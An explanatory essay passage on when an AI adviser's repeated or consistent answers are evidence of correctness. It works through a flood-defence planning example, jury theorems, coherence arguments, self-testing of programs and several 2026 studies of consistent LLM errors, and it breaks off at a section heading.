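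Linear programming is also a large part of practical planning. George Dantzig (not the van Dantzig of the dike formula) invented the simplex method for the US Air Force, and Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) says it is still among the most widely used tools for logistical decisions under complex constraints. In November 2026 OpenAI settled an old question about how fast linear programs can be solved. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier methods with a guaranteed speed could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new algorithm removes that dependence.

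A certificate of this kind proves only that the plan is best for the problem as someone wrote it down. If a landowner refuses to sell and there is room for only two kilometres of dike, the recommended plan is impossible, and the best plan becomes x = 2 and y = 4/3, which protects about 8,700 homes. The original proof is still correct, but it does not apply to the city's actual problem. Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) raises a similar worry about computer-checked mathematical proofs. If people translate a theorem into code incorrectly, the computer may verify a different theorem from the one they meant.

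### A case with no short proof in general

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places. Suppose a maintenance crew has to visit six pumping stations, three on each bank of an estuary. Stations on the same bank are 1 kilometre apart, and every crossing is 10 kilometres. An AI recommends a round trip with four 1-kilometre legs and two crossings. Anyone can add up the legs and confirm that the trip is 24 kilometres long.

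In this case it is also easy to prove that no trip is shorter. A round trip through six stations has six legs. At least two of them cross the water, which takes at least 20 kilometres in total, and the other four are at least 1 kilometre each, so the trip is at least 24 kilometres. But this proof depends on noticing that the stations fall into two groups. With 20 stations scattered along a winding coast, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips and there may be no obvious grouping, and no known form of proof stays short for every map.

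If there were a fast method for finding the shortest trip on any map, running it would show whether a recommended trip is the shortest. Whether such a method exists is a version of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Finding the shortest trip, known as the travelling-salesman problem, is one of tens of thousands of equivalent problems, and either all of them have fast methods or none do. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post from December 3, says that P versus NP is still open and that AI is unlikely to settle it soon. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that there is no fast method. Even without one, there might be short proofs that a trip is the shortest, but most complexity theorists doubt that they exist for every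 map.

A surprising result has not changed this in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving one of these equivalent problems always takes time that grows exponentially with its size. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, which grows more slowly than exponentially as problems get larger. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

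Even without a general method, a route can be proved optimal for a particular map. According to a list kept by the University of Waterloo, mathematicians solved a 318-city problem to proven optimality in 1980, one with 2,392 cities in 1987 and one with 85,900 in 2006. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) then provided code and data that together certify the 85,900-city solution. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that modern tools can often solve practical cases or get close to the best answer.

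An adviser that cannot prove its recommendation is the best may still be able to prove that no alternative is much better, and for most purposes that is enough. Suppose the crew could prove only that every round trip is at least 23 kilometres long. It would then know that its 24-kilometre trip is at most about 4% longer than necessary.

### Steady advice and optimal advice

An AI's advice can be inconsistent and still be nearly optimal. Suppose two plans have expected values of 100 and 99.9, and the AI recommends each of them half the time. Its repeatability is only 0.5, but a city that follows its advice loses just 0.05 in expected value on average, and never more than 0.1. The city would have little reason to pay for a study of which plan is better, since the study would probably cost more than the difference. If the plans tied exactly, every answer would be optimal and the repeatability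 would still be 0.5.

The reverse is more dangerous. Suppose the AI compares only construction costs. With the figures in the table's first row, it recommends the dikes every time, because €60 million is less than €120 million, and this advice costs the city an expected €20 million. As with an error in the map, asking again won't expose the mistake. A certificate wouldn't help either, because the AI could correctly prove that the dikes are the cheapest plan to build.

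If the AI splits its recommendations evenly between two plans, it may be guessing, or the plans may be almost equally good. The city could ask for the estimated value of each plan as well as the recommendation. If the estimates stay near 100 and 99.9 from run to run, the split more likely reflects a near-tie, though both estimates could share the same error. If they swing between 60 and 100, the AI probably has no stable view of what the plans are worth.

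### When nobody knows the probabilities

The barrier calculation assumed a 20% chance of a flood. Experts may not agree on any such number for sea levels and storms at the end of the century. Planners call this deep uncertainty, and some of them think it makes looking for the optimal plan a mistake.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), proposed examining a vast range of plausible futures and designing near-term strategies to do well across them, often by adapting later. Lempert (2015) summarizes this as "Seek robust, rather than optimal, strategies". Planners simulate each strategy in many futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and use those failures to improve it. A plan tuned to one forecast may do badly if the forecast is wrong, and Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive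 and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world.

Suppose the city has two flood plans. Plan A is built for a wet future and plan B is a compromise. Regret is how much worse the chosen plan turned out than the best plan would have been in the same future:

regret(a, s) = (highest value of any plan in s) − u(a, s).

| | Value if wet | Value if dry | Regret if wet | Regret if dry | Largest regret |
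|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan B | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Let p be the probability of the wet future. Plan A has an expected value of 10p, and plan B has 7p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + p. Plan A therefore has the higher expected value only if 9p > 6, or p is more than two-thirds. If experts' estimates of p range from 0.4 to 0.8, they fall on both sides of that threshold, so expected value doesn't determine which plan to choose. Plan B has the smaller maximum regret whatever p is.

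An AI that recommends plan A 97 times in 100 may be assuming each time that a wet future is 70% likely. The city would learn more from being told to choose A if it thinks a wet future is more than two-thirds likely, and B otherwise. Its engineers can check that threshold by hand, given the value of each plan in each future.

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend a different rule for such cases, called robust satisficing. The decision-maker asks what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. They think that aiming to maximise value may be self-deceptive when the uncertainty is this severe. If the city needs a value of at least 5, plan B delivers it in both futures and plan A in only one. But if the city needs at least 8, plan A delivers it in one future and plan B in neither, so the plan this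 rule favours depends on the minimum value the city sets.

One reply from people who favour expected value is that robust satisficing may depend on probabilities anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether it seems plausible only because it tacitly relies on probabilities of the kind that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. Suppose the city needs a value of 8, and Plan A achieves this in a wet future but not in a dry one. If the planners simulate one wet future and one dry one, Plan A succeeds in half of the simulations. If they simulate eight versions of the wet future and two of the dry one, it succeeds in 80%. The choice of simulations has much the same effect as assigning probabilities to the two futures, even though nobody stated any.

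Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for good enough when they could optimise in a way that takes robustness into account. If a bad result in the dry future would bankrupt the city, the planners can give that result a very low value, which lowers plan A's expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad still take the case for robust satisficing seriously. They discuss arguments for it from decision theory and voting theory, and use them to choose between versions of the rule.

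A stranger problem with minimising the largest regret is that adding a new plan can reverse the order of two existing ones. Adding a plan C, worth 17 if the future is wet and −10 if it is dry, raises the best possible result in the wet future to 17. Plan A's largest regret then becomes 7, plan B's becomes 10, and plan C's is 16. A now ranks above B, although neither plan has changed and C ranks last. This cannot happen when plans are ranked by expected value, because a new option can become the best but cannot reverse the order of the old ones.

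These replies count against treating minimax regret or satisficing as a definition of the right choice. They are weaker against using robust methods to find good plans. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* discusses this distinction using the example of flood walls, where analysts test existing plans across many futures and use the results to think of new ones, such as a different configuration of walls. Suppose the city's planners notice that plan A fails only in the dry future, so they design plan D, which starts small but has foundations strong enough for later additions. D is worth 9 if the future is wet and 5 if it is dry. With A, B and D on the list, D's largest regret is 1. Its expected value, 5 + 4p, is also the highest of the three whenever p is between one-third and five-sixths, which covers everything the experts believe. Both sides would therefore build D, though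 they would still disagree about why it is the right choice.

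## When is consistency evidence of correctness?

If an AI contradicts itself on a factual question, at least one of its answers is wrong. If it never contradicts itself, all of its answers may still be wrong. Suppose the city's engineers ask the AI 100 times whether the old dike would hold back a four-metre surge, and it answers yes 97 times and no 3 times. The dike would either hold or fail, so at least 3 of the answers are wrong, and possibly 97. If all 100 answers had been yes, the number of wrong ones would be either 0 or 100, and the answers alone could not tell the engineers which. (A contradiction proves an error only when the two answers exclude each other, and recommendations of two equally good plans do not.)

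### How much agreement should raise confidence

Agreement can still be evidence, but its strength depends on how the AI behaves when it is wrong. Say that the AI "agrees with itself" if at least 95 of 100 runs give the same answer. Before repeating the question, the engineers give the AI's usual answer a probability π of being right. Let a be the chance that the AI agrees with itself when that answer is right, and b the chance that it does so when the answer is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

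P(right, given agreement) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

Suppose π is 70%, a is 95% and b is 60%. Out of 1,000 such questions, the AI's usual answer is right on 700, and it agrees with itself on 665 of those. It is wrong on the other 300 and agrees with itself on 180 of those. So when the AI agrees with itself, its usual answer is right 665 times out of 845, or about 79%, up from 70%. If b is also 95%, the figure stays at 70%. If the AI agrees with itself more often when it is wrong, say with a at 80% and b at 95%, the figure falls to about 66%.

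In the first example, disagreement is much more informative than agreement. The AI disagrees with itself on 35 of the questions it gets right and 120 of those it gets wrong, so disagreement lowers confidence in an answer from 70% to 23%. An engineer who runs the test should expect confidence to rise slightly if the AI passes and fall sharply if it fails.

The rule also shows that lowering b can strengthen the evidence from agreement much more than raising a. Raising a from 95% to 100% increases the 79% to just under 80%, while halving b to 30% increases it to 88%. Replaying a stored answer raises both a and b to 100%, so agreement then provides no evidence that the answer is correct. The city cannot measure b on its own question, because it would have to know that the answer was wrong. It has to estimate b from questions with known answers and hope that its estuary question resembles them.

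### Noise and bias

When the answer is a number, we can split the error into noise, which is the scatter of repeated answers around their average, and bias, which is the gap between that average and the truth. Repeating the question reveals only the noise. Suppose the engineers ask how high the water can rise before it comes over the old quay. The true answer is 4 metres, but the map shows the quay 40 centimetres too high, so the AI's answers scatter around 4.4 metres with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres.

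Write θ for the true value, m for the average the AI would give over endless runs, and s for the standard deviation. A single answer x misses the truth by

x − θ = (x − m) + (m − θ).

Square both sides and average over runs. The cross term disappears, because x − m averages to zero, which leaves

average squared error = (m − θ)² + s².

With a bias of 0.4 metres and a standard deviation s of 0.1 metres, the mean squared error is 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17, so a typical answer misses by about 41 centimetres. Averaging 100 answers divides s² by 100 but does not change the bias, so the typical miss shrinks only to about 40 centimetres.

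We can estimate m and s from the runs, but not θ, which appears only in the bias term. If the quay were 4.4 metres high, an AI reading the same map would give the same scatter of answers, and its bias would be zero. No statistic calculated from the answers can distinguish that case from the actual one.

However, whether an error is bias or noise depends on what changes between runs. If the city used a separate survey of the quay for each of 25 runs, with independent errors of about 40 centimetres, the survey error would be noise instead of bias. The errors would mostly cancel, and the average would be off by only about 8 centimetres.

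### Majorities and shared mistakes

For a yes-or-no question, a majority vote does the work of an average. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the basic result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability p above one-half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. For n voters it is

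Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k voters from n. With 25 independent answers, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

Now suppose every run gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, perhaps because of an error in the map, and each run is right 75% of the time on the rest. A single answer is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.75).

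| Number of answers | Majority right if all answers are independent | Majority right if one question in five misleads every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 72% |
| 25 | 85% | 80% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

With five answers, the second AI even looks better. But more runs can't raise the accuracy of its majority answer above 80%, because each run adds another wrong vote on the misleading questions.

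Dietrich and List (2004) proved the general version in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors see only the evidence presented in court, not the crime itself, so as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. They also showed that even an unlimited number of jurors may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how much certainty that requires. If the city wants to be 90% sure and one map in five is misleading in this way, it should check the map instead of asking the AI again.

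Runs of a language model can be exactly independent when the model, prompt and settings are fixed, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) explain in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. But p is then the AI's chance of being right on this particular question, which may be below one-half. If p is 40%, a majority of 25 runs is right only 15% of the time, and adding more runs lowers that chance. Users can't detect this problem from the vote, because a 15–10 split is just as likely when p is 40% as when it is 60%.

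The encyclopedia entry describes the same difficulty as a tension between independence and competence, which Condorcet's theorem requires at once. If we hold fixed everything the voters share, such as the evidence, their remaining errors may be independent, but when the evidence is misleading, most of them will be wrong. The voters may be right more often than not if we average over all cases, but then their errors are correlated.

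Majorities still help in many realistic cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved that large crowds can be fallible but still more accurate than small groups. Their theorem requires that questions voters get right 60% of the time be at least as common as questions they get right 40% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of accuracy rates that add up to 100%. Without some such condition, voting can reduce accuracy. If an AI is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 40% of the time on the rest, a single answer is right 65% of the time, but a majority vote over a very large number of runs is right only about 50% of the time.

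Agreement from more sources doesn't necessarily add more evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers would repeat the guru's opinion whether or not it was true, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Different AI models are less alike than that, but they can also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

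### When unanimity is suspicious

With independent answers, unanimity soon becomes overwhelming. By Sasahara and colleagues' formula, the chance that K unanimous answers are right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ).

With p at 60%, that is 88% for five answers and 98% for ten. A small chance of a shared failure can undo this.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police line-ups. It assumes that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that in a fair line-up a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It also assumes that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. With these assumptions, three unanimous witnesses make guilt 94% likely, but ten make it only 59% likely, and twenty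 leave it close to 50%. Twenty witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick out a guilty suspect only about twice in a million times, so a biased line-up is a much better explanation for their agreement. The paper compares this result to an old rule of Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to condemn.

A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, found the conclusions mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated. Its author could not believe that confidence would fall to a coin toss, and suspected that the result depended on assuming independence. The fall does depend on the assumptions. If witnesses at a fair line-up recognised a guilty suspect 95% of the time, a long run of agreement would be evidence of guilt, because such agreement would be more likely at a fair line-up than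 at a biased one. Gunn and colleagues also assume that a biased line-up is biased for every witness, though they concede that the police might run it properly for some.

Whether unanimous AI answers are suspicious therefore depends on how consistent the AI usually is when it is right. If its answers to hard questions about rivers usually vary, 100 identical answers to such a question suggest a common cause, such as a stored answer or a sentence in the cost report that determines the answer. On an easy question, 100 identical answers are expected.

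### Does coherence make truth likelier?

Philosophers have long debated a broader version of the question, about claims that are coherent, meaning that they support each other without being identical. An AI's flood plan may be coherent, for example, because its cost estimate fits the construction schedule and the schedule fits the storm season. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, much of the modern debate goes back to a 1946 passage by C. I. Lewis about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable, because each witness, if wrong, could have told very many other stories.

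The number of possible stories matters a great deal. Suppose there are N possible answers, and each of two witnesses is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. If they agree, the chance that they are right is

r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/(N − 1)).

With r at 30%, the chance that an agreed answer is right is 36% if there are four possible answers and over 99% if there are a thousand. Agreement on the height of a gate to the nearest centimetre would therefore seem to be much stronger evidence than agreement on one of four plans. But the formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the alternatives. If two wrong witnesses gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, as the models did on Colombian law, agreement would lower the chance of their being right from 30% to 17%.

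Lewis thought each witness must have at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour denied this in 1985, arguing that if the witnesses were independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no single report deserved any belief on its own.

In standard probability theory, Lewis was right. If a report is no evidence by itself, the witness is as likely to make it when the claim is false as when it is true, so the ratio of these two chances is 1. If the reports are independent given whether the claim is true, their ratios multiply, and 1 × 1 is still 1. If each report were instead twice as likely when the claim is true, two reports would multiply the odds by 4 and raise a claim's probability from 20% to 50%. Michael Huemer published a proof of this kind in 1997, and Erik Olsson published one in 2002.

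Huemer later came to think his argument was mistaken. He proposed other definitions of independence and of a report without credibility, and showed that under them, reports with no individual credibility can together support a claim. The encyclopedia entry's objection is that this rescues BonJour by giving up the definitions that work well elsewhere in probability theory. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche accepts that witnesses need some individual credibility, but argues that coherentists never denied this; they deny only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs.

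Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and somewhat credible and other things are equal. They found pairs of three-claim sets where the more probable set depends on how reliable the sources are. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, some level of reliability makes the other one more probable.

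Olsson proved a related result in 2005 using only two witnesses who make the same claim. He held the witnesses' initial chance of being reliable fixed but let the claim's prior probability vary. A simplified case shows how a more coherent claim can end up less likely to be true. On one well-known measure, the coherence of two witnesses who agree is 1 divided by the prior probability of what they say, so agreement on something surprising counts as more coherent. If each report triples the odds that the claim is true, a claim with a prior of 1% scores 100 for coherence and ends up 8% likely, while one with a prior of 50% scores 2 and ends up 90% likely.

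Critics have mostly attacked the "other things being equal" conditions. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest a weaker claim, that by almost all the coherence measures philosophers take seriously, the more coherent of two sets of claims is usually more probable. This supports coherence as a rule of thumb, so the city has some reason to prefer a plan whose parts fit together, but only if the AI's separate claims are credible and don't all rest on the same map.

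### The Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test

In one part of computer science, consistent answers can establish almost everything about a program. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, found a way to test programs without knowing the right output for any input. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains it with remainders. Take a program P that should return the remainder when its input is divided by 7. Remainders add up: 10 leaves 3, 12 leaves 5, and 3 + 5 = 8 leaves 1, which is also what 22 leaves. The tester repeatedly picks two random numbers x and y and checks whether

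P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y),

where the sum on the right starts again from 0 when it reaches 7. Mathematicians call a function linear if it passes this check for every x and y.

A program could pass many random checks and still not be linear, so the test needs a theorem about how far from linear such a program can be. For functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues (1995) proved in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that a program that differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of its inputs fails each check with probability at least δ. A program that differs from every linear function on at least 1% of its inputs therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 checks, however many inputs there are. Blum and colleagues had already proved a weaker bound of 2δ/9 for other kinds of arithmetic, including remainders.

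A few hundred checks can establish so much because they relate all the answers to one another. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on linearity testing (2016) starts from a program f that rarely fails the checks. For any input x, each possible y gives an estimate, f(y) + f(x − y), of the value at x. Let g(x) be the most common estimate. If f fails fewer than two-ninths of the checks, then more than two-thirds of the estimates at every x agree. For any two inputs x and y, there is therefore a third input whose estimates equal g at x, y and x + y, which implies that g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). So g is exactly linear, and f agrees with it on most inputs.

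Yet the test cannot identify which linear function the program is close to. A program that always returns 0 passes every check, because 0 + 0 = 0. So does one that doubles its input before taking the remainder. To catch them, Warmbrand describes a second test, in which the tester picks a random z and checks whether

P(z + 1) = P(z) + 1.

When a random input z goes up by 1, the output should also go up by 1. The always-zero program fails this test every time, and the doubling program fails because its output goes up by 2. A linear function of this kind is determined by how much it changes when the input grows by 1, so only one function can pass both this test and the linearity test. Choosing z at random guards against a program that happens to be right at one well-known input. For functions on strings of 100 bits, the tester would have to check 100 values, one for each string with a single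 1 in it, and these would determine the other 10³⁰ or so.

Once a program P has passed, its user can correct its remaining mistakes. Suppose P is right on four inputs in five and always wrong on the fifth. If the user's own input x is one of the bad ones, asking again gives the same wrong answer. But the user can pick a random number y and calculate P(y) + P(x − y). Each term is wrong at most one time in five, so the sum is right at least 60% of the time, and a new y gives an independent attempt. By Condorcet's formula, the most common result of 25 attempts is right at least about 85% of the time, and more attempts bring this as close to 100% as the user likes. The earlier cap of 80% no longer applies because the user queries random inputs instead of relying on the program's answer at x.

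To get a similar guarantee for flood advice, the city would first need a relation that right answers to different questions must satisfy. For example, if the AI ranks the barrier above the dikes and the dikes above the buyout, it should rank the barrier above the buyout. Testers use relations like this to look for errors in AI models, but all 24 possible rankings of the four plans satisfy this one, including rankings by construction cost and alphabetical order. So the city would also need a theorem showing that only a few kinds of adviser can satisfy the relation it uses, and some known answers to identify the right one among them. To correct mistakes as well, it would need a way to break its question into random questions about other estuaries and combine the answers. Nobody has found such a method for choosing flood defences.

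For some parts of the advice, consistency comes closer to showing correctness. Suppose the engineers ask the AI for the barrier's expected total cost at many different flood probabilities p. The correct total is the construction cost plus p times the damage the barrier fails to prevent, so the right answers must lie on a straight line. If the AI's answers do, the engineers have only two numbers left to verify, the construction cost and the unprevented damage. With the wrong map, the AI assumes that the barrier prevents all of the damage and answers €120 million at every p, which is also a straight line. If the quay is low and the barrier prevents only 70% of the €1,000 million of damage, the correct line is 120 + 300p, and the city needs someone to measure the quay to find that out.

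## How often are consistent answers wrong?

The city cannot measure how often its AI gives consistent answers when it is wrong, but in 2026 several teams measured this for a range of models on questions with known answers.

### Consistent errors on finance questions

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) took 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Two sets came from levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, one came from an exam for market technicians, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables. One AI model altered each question in up to ten ways, and a second checked the altered versions. Some changes were cosmetic, such as shuffling the answer options or relabelling A, B and C as X, Y and Z. Others paraphrased the question, translated it, added irrelevant text or reversed its meaning so that a different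 answer became correct.

For each kind of change, GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 answered the original question and three variants. The researchers scored how well the four answers matched, from 0 (all different) to 1 (all the same), and counted 0.8 or more as high consistency. They collected 23,170 observations.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
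| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The models were consistent on 93% of the questions they got right and 60% of those they got wrong, close to the rates assumed earlier for the question about the old dike. A user who keeps only the consistent answers gives up about a tenth of the answers and cuts the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors remain.

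Raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 1 hardly reduces consistent errors, which made up 5.2% of all observations at the lower cut-off and 5.1% at the higher one. This is because four multiple-choice answers score just 0.59 if three match and one differs, so a set must be unanimous to pass even the 0.8 cut-off.

In 77.7% of the consistent errors, the researchers found the same wrong answer every time. The true share may be higher. There were 271 other consistent errors, which is also the total number of consistent errors on FinQA, where the answers are numbers instead of letters. Probably every consistent multiple-choice error repeated the same answer, and the check for identical answers missed numbers that were equal but written differently, such as 12.5% and 0.125.

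The share of errors that were consistent also varied with the questions, from 48% on the easier CFA level to 83% on FinQA. All these rates are less certain than 23,170 observations would suggest, because the observations come from only 800 questions, and a single question that a model gets wrong can count dozens of times.

### Harder questions and other models

Agreement was much weaker evidence of correctness in a study with harder questions and older models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. The participants asked each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation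 between how strongly a model agreed with itself and whether its majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

The most consistent model, gpt-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong on 52% of all GPQA entries, so its consistent answers were only slightly more likely to be right than its answers overall. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent but right about as often. When participants told gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step, 28% of its consistent answers were wrong.

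These models date from April 2025 and are much less capable than those of late 2026. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the test with fixed versions and again found that gpt-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller model but equally accurate. A check on Anthropic's models gave a similar result, though it used only 48 science questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

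The best evidence for newer models comes from *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested four systems on one statement about each of 93 contracts, for example whether the contract lets someone copy confidential information. Each system judged the statement 12 times, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside other statements. When all 12 answers matched, they were right 80% of the time for the weakest system and 92% for the best, Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test on 30 contracts, GPT-6 Astra gave 12 matching answers on 28 and was wrong on six of those. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 12 matching answers on 25 and was wrong on one of those. Thirty contracts are too few to rank the models, but a buyer who chose GPT-6 Astra for its consistency would have got more errors that repeating the question could not reveal.

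Agreement also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models the same general-knowledge questions ten times and counted nine matching answers as consistent. At a low temperature, the small model Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of the questions and right on 81% of those. At a high temperature, it was consistent on only 11% but right on 94% of those. An operator who lowers the temperature to make advice more consistent therefore makes that consistency weaker evidence that the advice is right. The city should ask what the temperature was before treating 97 matching answers as strong evidence.

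AI agents, which take several steps to complete a task, show a similar pattern. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models search documents to answer 200 questions that each required facts from more than one place. The table compares these results with the others. Ranges cover the models tested and, for Pinhanez and colleagues, three mid-sized models at three temperatures.

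| Study | Questions | Counted as consistent | Wrong overall | Wrong when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Gondara and Novikova | Finance | Score of at least 0.8 on 4 answers | 9% | 6% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Contracts | 12 of 12 answers | 15–25% | 8–20% |
| Mehta | Document search | 3 of 3 runs | 19–28% | 12–27% |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | General knowledge | 9 of 10 answers | 17–32% | 12–29% |
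| Ding, gpt-4.1 only | Graduate science | 40 of 50 answers | 52% | 48% |

In every study, consistent answers were wrong less often than answers in general, but their error rate was lower by anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The difficulty of the questions mattered more. Consistent answers from gpt-4.1 were about eight times as likely to be wrong on the graduate science questions as on the finance questions.

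Some models instead change their answers too easily. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared 13 models on reworded questions and found that overall accuracy barely changed, but some models switched between right and wrong answers on more than 23% of the questions.

### Majority votes

Developers have used agreement to choose answers as well as to judge them. In a method called self-consistency, a model works through a problem several times and returns its most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which making 40 attempts per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method can work even when a model is usually wrong. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer appears only 7% of the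 time, so the right one is the most common.

Voting corrects fewer errors when the model is stronger. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models five times on each question of the American law school admission test. On one official test, the leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions, and the few questions they got wrong, they got wrong every time. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers. Small models were unanimous on 35% to 45% of those questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. On the 93 contracts, a vote of three changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

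On hard questions, voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most of the questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small models each GPQA question 64 times. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because a few questions improved a great deal. Someone with one decision to make therefore cannot assume that voting will help.

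No one has found a reliable way to improve the vote by giving more weight to confident answers, either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared seven such methods across eight models and five question sets, and none significantly beat a plain vote. It also found that the same models made fewer errors with written reasoning than without it, but those errors were more concentrated on the same wrong answers. A model can therefore improve while its remaining errors become harder to detect by asking again.

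### Errors that models share

The city could put its question to several companies' models instead of asking one model 100 times, but this helps less than it would if the models made independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

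The two models in the finance study also tended to be wrong on the same items. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova compared them on 4,264 items that both had answered. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 items. Both were wrong on 282, and 159 of these shared errors were consistent.

But models can share more errors than independence would predict without sharing a misconception. This can happen when a few questions are hard for every model, badly worded, or marked with the wrong answer. Choosing the same wrong option is better evidence of a common cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4.1 were both wrong on 14 of the science questions in Ding's check and chose the same option on 10 of them. Chance would produce about five matches, given how often each model chose each wrong letter.

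A minority answer may therefore deserve more attention than a vote gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models, far more than their majority vote got right. The vote did not show which model was right. But if one model out of 15 told the city to raise the dikes because the quay looked low on older surveys, the engineers could check that reason by measuring the quay.

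### Why wrong answers agree

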